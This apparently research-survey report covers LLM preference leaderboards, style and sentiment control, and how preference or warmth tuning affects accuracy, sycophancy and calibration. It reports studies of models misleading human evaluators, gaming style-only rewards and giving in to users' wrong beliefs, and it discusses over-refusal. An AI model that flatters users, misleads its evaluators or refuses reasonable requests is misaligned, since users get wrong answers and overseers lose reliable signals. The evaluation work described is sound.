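The adjustment left the top model in place but moved several others by many places. Tied models share a rank in this table.

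| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The two models that fell furthest were small, inexpensive versions of larger ones, and voters had rated them as highly as much stronger systems. Ranks can exaggerate such drops when scores are close. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes a case where removing two of 57,477 votes changed the top model.

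### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic test that uses an LLM judge to compare a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Early versions rewarded length so reliably that developers could raise a model's score by making its answers longer. Dubois and colleagues addressed this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, which LMSYS cites as a precedent for its own method.

The regression predicts the judge's verdict from the model's identity, the difference in length between its answer and the baseline's, and the difficulty of the question. The corrected win rate is the average predicted chance of winning across all the questions, with the length term set to zero. It estimates how often the judge would choose the model if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

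The length term is

tanh((length of A − length of B) / standard deviation of the length differences)

Tanh is close to a straight line near zero and flattens out at 1 and −1. If the standard deviation is 200 tokens, an answer that is 200 tokens longer gets a value of 0.76, one that is 400 tokens longer gets 0.96, and any further length adds almost nothing. Arena's version depends on proportions, so it gives the same value for 40 tokens against 20 as for 2,000 against 1,000. The AlpacaEval term is 0.10 in the first case and almost 1 in the second.

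Neither formula is correct for every task. Twenty extra tokens may be a large change in the answer to a factual question but a trivial one in an essay. The AlpacaEval correction also adjusts only for length, so a model can still raise its score through headings, a warm tone or a resemblance to the judge's own writing.

### Tone, confidence and flattery

Arena's original style control leaves out tone, which Arena later added as "sentiment control". Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled each response's tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, and the regression also included the number of emojis. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which has a more neutral style, rose. A positive tone still had a strong effect when Arena removed the formatting features from the regression.

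In direct comparisons, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. They lost even to very negative answers, which won 54% of the time, and Arena suggests that this comes from users who ask the chatbot to insult them for fun. These win rates don't adjust for which models wrote the answers. If better models are also more cheerful, some of the advantage of positive answers comes from better content.

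Sentiment control can't detect flattery reliably, because Arena instructed the labelling model to ignore the user's messages, and whether an answer agrees with the user depends on what the user said. An answer that calmly endorses a false belief would be labelled neutral, as would one that calmly corrects it. Controlling for sentiment and length also doesn't account for expressed confidence, since "The treaty was signed in 1648" and "I think the treaty was signed in 1648" have the same tone and almost the same length.

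Refusals also affect preference scores. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined battles between GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and attributed the result partly to GPT-4o mini's distinctive lists and line breaks and partly to Claude refusing too many requests. LMSYS mentions refusal-related words as a feature that a regression could control for. Any such regression depends on what someone decides to count as style, and refusing a reasonable request is a failure of substance. Controlling for it would hide a difference that users have good reason to care about.

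### Llama 4 Maverick on Arena

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and highlighted the Arena score of one of them, Maverick. The score came from a different version than the one the public could download. Arena said Meta should have said more clearly that it had customised this experimental version to appeal to human raters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles, with the answers and votes, added the public version to the site, and tightened its policies.

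The customised version had entered the leaderboard in second place. The public version entered at about 32nd.

This comparison shows unusually directly how tuning for preference can change a ranking, because both models came from one developer in one release. The experimental model's fall under sentiment control suggests that tone and emojis produced part of its lead. But the change in rank can't be attributed to style alone, because Meta did not publish how the training of the two versions differed, and the extra tuning may have improved the substance of some answers. The votes also don't show whether the customised version was more or less accurate than the public one. Anyone who downloaded Maverick because of its Arena rank got a model that voters liked much less.

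### AutoEval and agreement with voters

Arena can take days to collect enough human votes to score a new model. In July 2026 it introduced AutoEval, which gives a provisional score in under an hour by using a reward model in place of human voters. Arena trained the reward model on millions of past human votes. AutoEval takes real prompts and answers from the site, has the new model answer the same prompts, and uses the reward model to rate both answers to each prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between the two rewards into a fractional vote. AutoEval then combines these votes with the human votes for other models and calculates the score as usual.

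Arena tested AutoEval with a reward model trained on data up to the end of April 2026 and applied to models released later. Its rankings correlated with the live scores at above 0.98. When two models were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval picked the higher-ranked one over 90% of the time, and above 15 points it was always right. A 10-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of only 51.4%, so the reward model can reproduce quite small differences in voters' taste. It also predicted individual human preferences 8–10% more accurately than LLM judges based on GPT-5 and Gemini 3.

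All of these tests measure agreement with voters. If voters favour long or cheerful answers, a reward model that predicts their votes perfectly must favour those answers too. A reward model could predict votes better than an LLM judge but be worse at judging accuracy, if the LLM judge notices errors that voters miss. Arena's tests of AutoEval did not compare its judgments with known correct answers, although Arena launched a separate ranking in the same month that takes factual accuracy into account.

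The correlation may also weaken as developers use the score. Arena recommends AutoEval for choosing the most promising models from a large pool, which is a form of best-of-n selection. Choosing among a few finished models exploits the reward model's errors only slightly, but choosing among hundreds of training runs or training against AutoEval directly would exploit them much more. The 0.98 correlation comes from models whose developers had no chance to do either.

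### Is style part of quality?

*How RLHF works, part 2*, from the newsletter Interconnects, argues that style is intertwined with information and that a model that is more fun to use has delivered something of value. It therefore rejects the assumption behind style correction, that length and formatting distract from an answer's real quality. Its example is Llama 3 Instruct, whose high Arena scores people attributed to a more enjoyable personality. It also discusses Starling Beta, which gained ten places on Arena after preference tuning. Starling's answers became longer, and the newsletter judges that the extra length helped the raters.

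The argument is persuasive because length and quality often share a cause. In LMSYS's example, explaining a reasoning problem step by step makes an answer both longer and more likely to be correct. Style control adjusts for length regardless of its cause, so it also removes some credit for the reasoning.

A hypothetical case shows how large this error could be. Suppose voters ignore length, choose the correct answer 73% of the time when only one is correct, and otherwise choose at random. Suppose also that in pairs where one answer is a standard deviation longer, only the longer answer is correct in 40% of pairs and only the shorter one in 13%. The longer answer will then win 56% of votes, the same advantage that LMSYS measured for length. All of that advantage comes from accuracy, but style control would attribute it to length and remove it.

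The real figure probably combines both effects. If so, padding raises ordinary Arena scores, and style control removes some of the credit that models earn for useful explanation. GPT-4o mini's 6th place and its adjusted 11th place are then better read as a range than as a choice between a wrong rank and a right one. That range reflects only the features in the regression, so an adjustment for tone could move the model outside it. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard with its own form of style control.

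A style that only an LLM judge rewards is hard to defend as a benefit to users. Interconnects describes part of this problem as the "chattiness paradox". Many developers used preference tuning to raise their scores on AlpacaEval and similar tests without a proportional gain on Arena. Some papers even reported that models with 7 billion parameters had beaten GPT-4, a claim Interconnects calls ridiculous. If users had valued the talkative style, Arena's human voters should have rewarded it too.

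Human approval is conclusive only for qualities that people can judge by reading. Readers know whether a list made an answer easier to follow, and can reasonably prefer it for that. But they may not know that a date or a dosage is wrong, and clear formatting makes the error easier to absorb. If two answers are equally accurate, the more readable one is better, but readability is no reason to discount a loss of accuracy.

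To measure how much of the length effect comes from padding, researchers would need to show voters randomly assigned versions of the same answer. One version could repeat points, and another of the same length could add missing steps to an explanation. If voters rewarded both equally, they would be responding to length itself, but if they rewarded only the added steps, correcting for length would remove credit for useful content. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials on length and formatting.

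## What happens to accuracy when a model is tuned for preference or tone?

Some experiments that tested the same models before and after tuning found a clear loss of accuracy, while others found no loss or even a gain. The best-documented loss came from training models to sound warmer, which is related to preference tuning but different. The evidence on preference tuning itself comes mostly from small or old models, and critics have challenged one of the best-known results.

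### Warmer models and factual errors

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) started from 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite all 3,667 of the chatbot's responses in a warmer style, with more empathy, informal wording and validation of the user, without changing the meaning or the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewrites: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o.

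The researchers used supervised fine-tuning, with no preference data, reward model or DPO, and their experiment shows that a change of tone can reduce accuracy. Human raters confirmed that the new answers seemed warmer, but the researchers did not measure whether people preferred them. The advantage of a positive tone in Arena's votes suggests that many users would.

Each model answered the same questions in free text before and after the training. The questions came from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as questions about a relative) and Disinfo (resistance to promoting conspiracy theories). The researchers used all 125 Disinfo questions and 500 from each of the other tests. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its marks against human judgments.

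The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the test. After they were trained to sound warmer, their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points in a regression that adjusted for the test and the model.

The gap depended on what else the user wrote. The researchers added a sentence about the user's feelings or relationship with the model to some versions of the questions, and a wrong belief to others, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

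| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger, happiness and closeness did not significantly change the gap. The gap grew when users expressed wrong beliefs, which is evidence of sycophancy because the original models saw the same messages and agreed with the user less often.

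The paper's abstract gives a larger increase, 10 to 30 points, and the main text does not explain how this relates to the average of 7.43. The range cannot describe the typical result on plain questions, because the average increase was below 10 points on all four tests. It more likely describes the worst-affected models and conditions. The chart of results by condition shows losses of up to about 25 points for Qwen-32b, but only about 6 for GPT-4o. The 7.43 average is the better estimate for a plain question to an average model in the study. All five models date from 2024, so the figure may not hold for current ones.

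Most of the problem would not have shown up on two common benchmarks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warmth training did not broadly reduce ability, but changed how the models answered open-ended questions. These benchmarks differ from the four main tests in subject, answer format and sampling settings, so the comparison can't show which difference kept the scores from falling.

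Answer length explains very little of the loss in accuracy. The warm models wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter answers were wrong slightly more often. The error rate was 0.32 percentage points higher for each 100 fewer characters, so the 143-character difference accounts for a little under half a point. When the regression controlled for length, the error rate still rose by 6.99 points.

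The researchers also tested whether any fine-tuning on these conversations would have reduced accuracy similarly. They trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on "cold" rewrites of the same responses, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, and they made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the test conditions. This is good evidence that the style of the rewrites mattered, but it does not completely isolate the effect of warmth, because directness might improve accuracy on its own.

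### Is warmth the cause, or fine-tuning?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the Nature study lacked a necessary control: a model trained on the original responses, with no change of tone. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same source and fine-tuned three models with about 8 billion parameters each, once on the original responses and once on warm rewrites.

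Both versions lost accuracy. The table shows the average of their published results on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA. Both studies used these three benchmarks, though not always in the same format.

| Model | Change with original responses (points) | Change with warm rewrites (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.3 | −6.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | −5.7 | −6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | −9.0 | −5.3 |
| Average | −6.3 | −5.9 |

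Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the benchmark tasks. The training data consisted of long chats on many subjects, while the benchmarks consist of single questions with definite answers. A model that adapts to the chats may become worse at answering the questions, whatever the tone of the chats.

This explanation does not account for the cold models in the Nature study, which were trained on the same conversations as the warm models and mostly kept their accuracy. A mismatch in subject matter should have lowered accuracy in both. But Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold control only on their three largest models, which do not include Llama-8b, the model whose MMLU score fell. Small models may lose accuracy after almost any fine-tuning of this kind, while larger ones lose it mainly when the new style is warm.

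The training answers also differed, since GPT-4o wrote both the warm and the cold versions in the Nature study, whereas the control in the later study used the chatbot's own responses, which may have been less accurate than a GPT-4o rewrite. Unlike the Nature study, Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, which could hide an effect of warmth because they leave a model little room to soften or evade an answer. Models answered TriviaQA freely in both studies, but the results there are also inconclusive. Llama and Qwen each lost 4 points more after training on warm rewrites than on the original responses, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 9 points less.

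Instructing a model to be warm can change its accuracy without any training, but the direction depends on the model and the task. When Shi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o mini to be warm, using the wording from the Nature study, its TriviaQA score fell from 73.2% to 62.0%, a drop that fine-tuning data cannot explain. The same prompt halved Llama's score on a test of medical reasoning but raised its GSM8K score from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because a long, detailed prompt encouraged it to work through the problems. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm prompts caused smaller and less consistent losses than warm fine-tuning.

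Shi and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on 4,803 examples they chose to match the subjects of the benchmarks. When the answers in these examples were warm, scores on the same three tests fell by an average of only 0.6 points, compared with 5.9 for the warm chats. Most of the examples came from the training portions of datasets related to the tests, so the models had been trained on similar questions. The result shows that a model can become warmer with almost no loss of accuracy on factual questions. However, all three models became less honest on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, and their scores fell by 9 to 23 points. MASK has only 125 items, so the size of each fall is uncertain, but all three models did better when the training varied the tone by subject.

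The paper's results support the conclusion in its main text that the training data and the choice of tone both matter. The abstract makes the stronger claim that warmth is not the root cause of the damage. In one preliminary run, the researchers used reinforcement learning with a reward for empathy, which is closer to preference tuning. The model became more empathetic, but its factual recall and honesty got worse.

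### Human approval and true correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests preference tuning more directly. It measures how often people approve of a model's answers, how often the answers are correct, and how often people misjudge them, both before and after tuning, in reading comprehension and programming. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the kind of preference tuning that uses a reward model.

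In the reading task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers tuned it against one of two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Arena votes. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the researchers rewarded a different model when its programs passed the two easiest tests for each problem. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write tests of their own.

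| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True correctness hardly improved in any of these cases. With the first reward model, the readers had an error rate of 58.5%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The readers and students did not try less hard after tuning. The readers used the full three minutes for both models, and the students spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs.

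Before tuning, a model might start by defending one answer and finish by defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. After tuning, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. Programs written by the tuned models were harder to read, and many incorrect ones passed all the tests the students wrote.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* would be strong evidence that a tuned model can sound more helpful without improving, but its experiments may have been faulty. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may account for a significant portion of the findings. According to their review, the bugs made the training unrealistic and especially easy for a model to exploit. They corrected the bugs in one of the experiments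 and found no evidence for the original claims.

As a check, Wen and colleagues had also used true correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, and the evaluators were misled far less often. This suggests the learning algorithm worked, but it doesn't rule out faults in the other rewards or in the information the models received. The critics repeated only one experiment, so they have not refuted the rest. Chandna and colleagues also accept the general argument that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Until someone repeats the corrected experiments on a larger scale, the numbers in the table are not a reliable estimate of what ordinary preference tuning does.

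### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

Some experiments reward style directly, without human raters. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward formula that counted case citations, legal terms and words but gave no credit for correctness. The training algorithm sampled eight answers to each question and made those that scored above the group's average more likely.

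The test consisted of 320 yes-or-no legal questions. The model was told to read a scenario, answer the question and end with a line giving the answer as yes or no. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, as 141 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 went from wrong to right. Converting the published percentages into counts suggests that the model did not lose nearly all its legal ability, although the drop in accuracy alone makes it look that way.

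| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 160 | 23 |
| Incorrect answer | 128 | 12 |
| No answer in the required form | 32 | 285 |

The trained model gave 12 incorrect answers, so at least 129 of the 141 losses came from giving no usable answer. When it did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training. It gave too few answers for this to show an improvement, and the same measure fell on a smaller set of questions. The original model also had little ability to lose, since it did only slightly better than chance when it answered.

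A length limit may have cut off the missing answers, so their absence may not reflect any tendency to avoid commitment. Sahoo and Shenk limited each response to 256 tokens, and the answer had to come last. The reward kept rising with length beyond that limit. The average response grew from 107 to 193 words, and by the end of training the responses filled the available space. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations without retesting the model with a higher limit.

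Accuracy on 84 separate questions fell early in training, from 50% after 15 steps to 33% after 45, out of 476 steps in total. The reward formula never favoured correct answers, so it did not produce the initial gain in quality that is common with reward models trained on preferences. The experiment covers one model and one training run with an artificial reward, and it is best read as an illustration of what happens when only style is rewarded. Real raters would probably object to a legal answer that never reached a conclusion.

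### InstructGPT's alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues reported a milder loss with InstructGPT in 2022. Reinforcement learning made the model better at following instructions, but it scored below GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They called this loss an "alignment tax".

Their remedy was to keep reminding the model of its original training. During reinforcement learning, they mixed in updates on text from GPT-3's pretraining data, which added a third term to the training objective:

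average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ × average log π(pretraining text)

The new term is larger when the tuned model still gives high probability to ordinary text, and γ sets its weight. This mixture greatly reduced the performance losses without making raters like the answers less, and it worked better than increasing the KL penalty. InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on some of the reading and translation tests.

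The same tuning improved accuracy on other tasks. When a task required the model to use only the information in the prompt, as in summarising a document, InstructGPT invented facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also gave truthful and informative answers to TruthfulQA questions about twice as often as GPT-3. Because the baseline is GPT-3 and not the supervised fine-tuned version, these gains cannot all be attributed to preference tuning. Still, a tuned model can score lower on some benchmarks and be more truthful on other tasks.

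### Cases where accuracy held or improved

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compared several preference-tuning methods, all starting from the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which had already been through supervised fine-tuning. DPO and KTO scored highest for factuality on unfamiliar prompts. KTO is similar to DPO but learns from answers individually labelled good or bad, so it does not need pairs.

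The researchers used a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, to compare each answer with a reference answer. The factuality score is the share of answers it rated at least as good as the reference on factual grounds. These results are for nearly deterministic sampling, where a model usually picks its most likely next word.

| Model | Prompts like the training data | AlpacaEval prompts | Harder instructions |
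|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.1% | 62.0% | 75.8% |
| After DPO | 77.9% | 63.4% | 82.7% |
| After KTO | 78.3% | 65.8% | 83.9% |
| After ORPO | 80.3% | 64.2% | 77.1% |

Most of the gains are small, but models tuned with DPO and KTO improved by 7 to 8 points on the harder instructions. The paper also evaluates PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT, but its appendix gives two conflicting sets of results. On the harder instructions, one set puts PPO slightly below the starting model and the other puts it well above, so neither is reliable enough to draw a conclusion from.

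This gain is weaker evidence than a gain on a benchmark with an answer key, mainly because an LLM judge supplied the scores. The judge agreed with human annotators on 77.6% of factuality judgments. The researchers also defined factuality to include completeness, and the judge rated the DPO and KTO answers as much less concise than the starting model's. Longer answers could have earned credit for covering more or for looking thorough.

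For summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers replaced the judge with a classifier that detects claims the source does not support. The share of factual summaries was 83.0% for the starting model, 82.8% after DPO and 82.9% after KTO, so preference tuning made almost no difference. With more random sampling, the starting model dropped to 75.8%, while the DPO and KTO models stayed above 80%. Tuning seems to have made the summaries' accuracy less sensitive to random word choices, which is an advantage if an assistant uses such settings.

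Janiak and colleagues also added safety examples to the preference data but not to the supervised data, so they cannot attribute every difference between the tuned models and the starting model to the use of preferences. However, the safety examples are unlikely to have improved factual answers.

The Tülu 3 paper reports that DPO raised the model's scores in mathematics and instruction following as well as its win rate on AlpacaEval. The mathematics and instruction-following benchmarks are checked automatically, so a judge's taste cannot explain those gains. The result shows that a higher preference score does not have to come at the expense of capability.

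### When does tuning cost accuracy?

The choice of tuning method explains little about what happens to accuracy. DPO slightly lowered world knowledge scores in Feuer and colleagues' experiments, but maintained or improved factuality in Janiak and colleagues'. The two groups used different models, data and measures. Their results could both hold if DPO made answers more complete and better suited to the question while slightly weakening the recall of facts, but this is a guess because nobody has scored the same DPO models in both ways.

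The content of the preferred answers probably matters more than the tuning method. In *Stylized user preference alignment with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira (2025) trained a very small Qwen model separately on three versions of the same preference dataset, using identical settings. Another model had rewritten the preferred answers to be persuasive, sycophantic or authoritative. On accuracy benchmarks, the persuasive model beat 68% of the other models in the study on average, the sycophantic one 40% and the authoritative one 30%. These figures rank six models against each other and don't measure how many questions each got right. The study is too small to establish which styles are dangerous, but it suggests that some styles can reduce accuracy much more than others.

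The studies differ most clearly in whether training rewarded correct answers at all. The legal experiment did not, and the rate of correct answers fell sharply. Wen and colleagues saw correctness improve when they rewarded it directly. Most real preference data falls between these cases, because raters usually prefer correct answers when they can recognise them. Tuning should therefore be safer for tasks where errors are obvious, such as following an instruction to write three sentences, than for obscure facts or long arguments that few raters will check.

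Accuracy also depends on how well the training data fits the intended use. The 8-billion-parameter models lost about 6 points after training on general chats, whether or not the chats were warm, and less than 1 point after training on warm answers to relevant questions. InstructGPT lost less accuracy when its developers mixed in pretraining text. Some of the accuracy lost during preference tuning is therefore ordinary forgetting, which would also have happened with neutral answers. A developer can detect this by training a control model on the same prompts without changing the style of the answers.

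Errors that appear only when a user is sad or mistaken are unlikely to come from forgetting. A model that answers a plain question correctly, but gives in when the user suggests a wrong answer, still has the relevant knowledge. In the Nature study, warmth training made this kind of error more common. OpenAI's withdrawal of a sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 suggests that the problem also occurs in deployed models. Accuracy on exam questions with no personal context is an incomplete measure of the risk when people consult an assistant about their health or worries.

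## Which benchmarks can reveal a loss that a preference score hides?

A team that ran only MMLU and GSM8K would have missed most of the damage to the warm models in the Nature study. Tuning can make a model forget facts, reason less well, invent claims, sound too sure or give in to the user, and each type of benchmark detects only some of these problems.

### Multiple-choice questions

A multiple-choice test such as MMLU takes little compute and needs no judge, because a program can compare the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A to D. It detects broad forgetting, such as Llama-8b's loss on MMLU after warmth training. Guessing makes the test a little less sensitive. A model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest scores k + (1 − k)/4, so if k falls by 8 percentage points, the score falls by only 6.

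The multiple-choice format has a bigger weakness. A model that can't recall a name may still recognise it in a list, and the format prevents it from giving the vague or softened answers that may cause most of the harm from tuning for tone.

The same knowledge can produce different results on free-text and multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model answering a question freely gives the right name 50% of the time, a wrong name 20% of the time and a vague reply 30% of the time. After tuning, the figures are 35%, 20% and 45%, so free-text accuracy has fallen by 15 points. If the question instead offers the two names as options A and B, a vague reply is no longer possible. If the relative probabilities carry over, the model gives the right name a probability of 71% before tuning and 64% afterwards. A program that records only the more probable option marks the model correct both times.

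The opposite can also happen if a new friendly opening sentence keeps the program from finding the letter. To separate these effects, a team can ask both models the same questions in both formats, with the same sampling settings.

### Short factual questions and the choice to abstain

SimpleQA Verified has 1,000 factual questions, first developed by OpenAI and later cleaned up by Google. The answers are mostly dates, names, numbers and places. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, the questions are not multiple choice, and a grader model marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The last category matters for preference tuning because raters may prefer a confident guess to an admission of ignorance.

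Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, use a similar scheme for 2,104 questions that test a model's memory. They report the share of all questions it gets right (accuracy), the share it declines (the hedging rate), and

attempted accuracy = correct answers / questions attempted

Suppose a model gets 40% of questions right and 20% wrong and declines the other 40%. After tuning, it gets 45% right and 50% wrong and declines 5%. Its accuracy has risen by 5 points, but it gives more than twice as many wrong answers, and its accuracy on the questions it attempts has dropped from 67% to 47%. Two real models differ in a similar way in the FACTS results. OpenAI's o3 had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5 (57.0% against 55.7%), but it declined only 1.9% of the questions, while GPT-5 declined 13.3%. As a result, o3 answered about 41% of the questions wrong, and GPT-5 about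 31%.

A model's willingness to guess can badly distort its score. When Epoch AI used the bare questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) gives Claude Haiku 4.5 a score of 5.5% on this benchmark, and Google noted that the model consistently refused to answer. If it also declined 82% of the questions in that test, it was right on about 30% of those it attempted.

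In August 2026 Epoch began adding an instruction that tells models the exercise is a guessing game with no penalty for mistakes. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. The instruction makes comparisons of knowledge fairer, but it would hide the change in the invented example above, where tuning made the model guess more. Evaluators checking a tuned model should run the questions with the instruction to estimate what the model knows, and without it to see how the model behaves when it doesn't know.

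### Long answers

Preference tuning often makes answers longer, and the added text can contain errors that single-fact questions miss. FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind (2024) launched with 1,719 examples, tests long answers about a document. The model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, such as for a summary, and an instruction to use no other information. In the current version, two LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, check whether the document supports the answer. One unsupported claim is enough for a judge to fail the answer.

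A model could do well on such a test by writing almost nothing. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell and is told only that the company faced challenges. The judges therefore also check whether the answer addresses the request, and an evasive answer counts as inaccurate.

The image part of FACTS scores completeness and correctness separately, which is useful if tuning has changed the length of the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro included the essential facts in 67.7% of its answers and avoided contradicting known facts in 58.8%. For GPT-5, the figures were 59.9% and 64.7%. Their overall scores, which count only answers that do both, were less than 3 points apart. A tuned model that writes longer answers could likewise become more complete and less correct with little change in its overall score.

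The main weakness of FACTS Grounding is its judges. On 320 responses that people had rated, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human verdict 76% of the time and GPT-5 did so 72% of the time. About four-fifths of those responses were grounded, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with people more often than either model did. Cheng and colleagues chose these two because they were better at finding ungrounded responses. Random errors largely average out over many answers, but if a judge is more lenient towards fluent or confident writing, a change in style alone could raise the factuality score.

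FACTS Grounding also can't detect a loss of general knowledge, because the document supplies the facts. For long answers from memory, evaluators need a slower method that splits each answer into claims and checks them one at a time.

### Mathematics, code and instructions

Mathematics and code problems with automatic checks detect weaker multi-step reasoning. They also detect answers that never reach a usable conclusion, which was the main failure in the legal experiment. They are poor tests of factual recall, and they don't test whether a model corrects a user's mistakes. A model can solve every equation and still accept a user's false belief about a medicine.

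*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou et al., 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark of roughly 500 prompts with requirements that a program can verify, such as a minimum number of words or a keyword that must appear three times. It is a good test of whether a model has begun to put a favoured style ahead of the user's instructions, as when it adds a list to an answer that should be one paragraph. IFEval does not check truth, so a false answer that meets the requirements passes.

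IFEval has a strict score and a loose one. For the loose score, an answer also passes if it follows the instruction after removing asterisks and the first or last line, where models tend to put remarks such as "Hope this helps". If tuning lowers the strict score but not the loose one, the model has probably added pleasantries or bold text but can still follow the instruction.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To measure this, evaluators sort the answers into groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

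ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|, summed over the groups b

Here n_b is the number of answers in a group and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 70 are right, and another 100 with 60% confidence and 60 are right. The first group is off by 0.20 and the second by 0, so the error is 0.10.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that GPT-4's calibration error on part of MMLU rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. The comparison covers all of OpenAI's post-training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning, and a result from a 2023 model doesn't show how large the effect is today.

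The tuning formula from the first section suggests why this could happen without any loss of accuracy. Suppose a model chooses between two answers on every question, gives its favourite a probability of 70%, and is right 70% of the time. If tuning rewards commitment by adding 1.39 to the favourite's reward, then with β = 1 the favourite's probability rises to 90%. The model still picks the same answers, so its multiple-choice score stays at 70%, but it is now overconfident by 20 percentage points.

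Calibration can't replace accuracy, because a model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence has a calibration error of zero. The result also depends on where the confidence figure comes from. OpenAI used the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters, which some commercial services don't provide. Evaluators can instead ask the model for a percentage. But users mostly see confidence in the wording of an answer, and tuning can change the wording and the probabilities by different amounts.

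### Adding pressure to a question

Any short factual question can also test whether a model gives in to the user. The basic design uses four versions of each question, all with the same correct answer.

| Version | What the user writes |
|---|---|
| Plain | Which vitamin prevents scurvy? |
| Emotion | Which vitamin prevents scurvy? I'm feeling really low today. |
| Wrong belief | Which vitamin prevents scurvy? I think it's vitamin D. |
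| Both | Which vitamin prevents scurvy? I'm feeling really low today. I think it's vitamin D. |

Ibrahim and colleagues wrote five statements by hand for each of three categories, which were the user's emotional state, the user's relationship with the model, and how much depended on the answer. They assigned the statements to questions at random, then used the same pairings for every model so that none got an easier set. To create the wrong beliefs, they inserted incorrect answers from the original datasets into standard templates. If a dataset lists no incorrect answers, the evaluator has to supply plausible ones, because few models will accept an obviously false claim, such as that scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin Z.

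The tuned model may make more mistakes on the plain questions as well, so the measure of extra sycophancy is a difference between two differences:

(tuned model's errors with the belief − its errors without it) − (starting model's errors with the belief − its errors without it)

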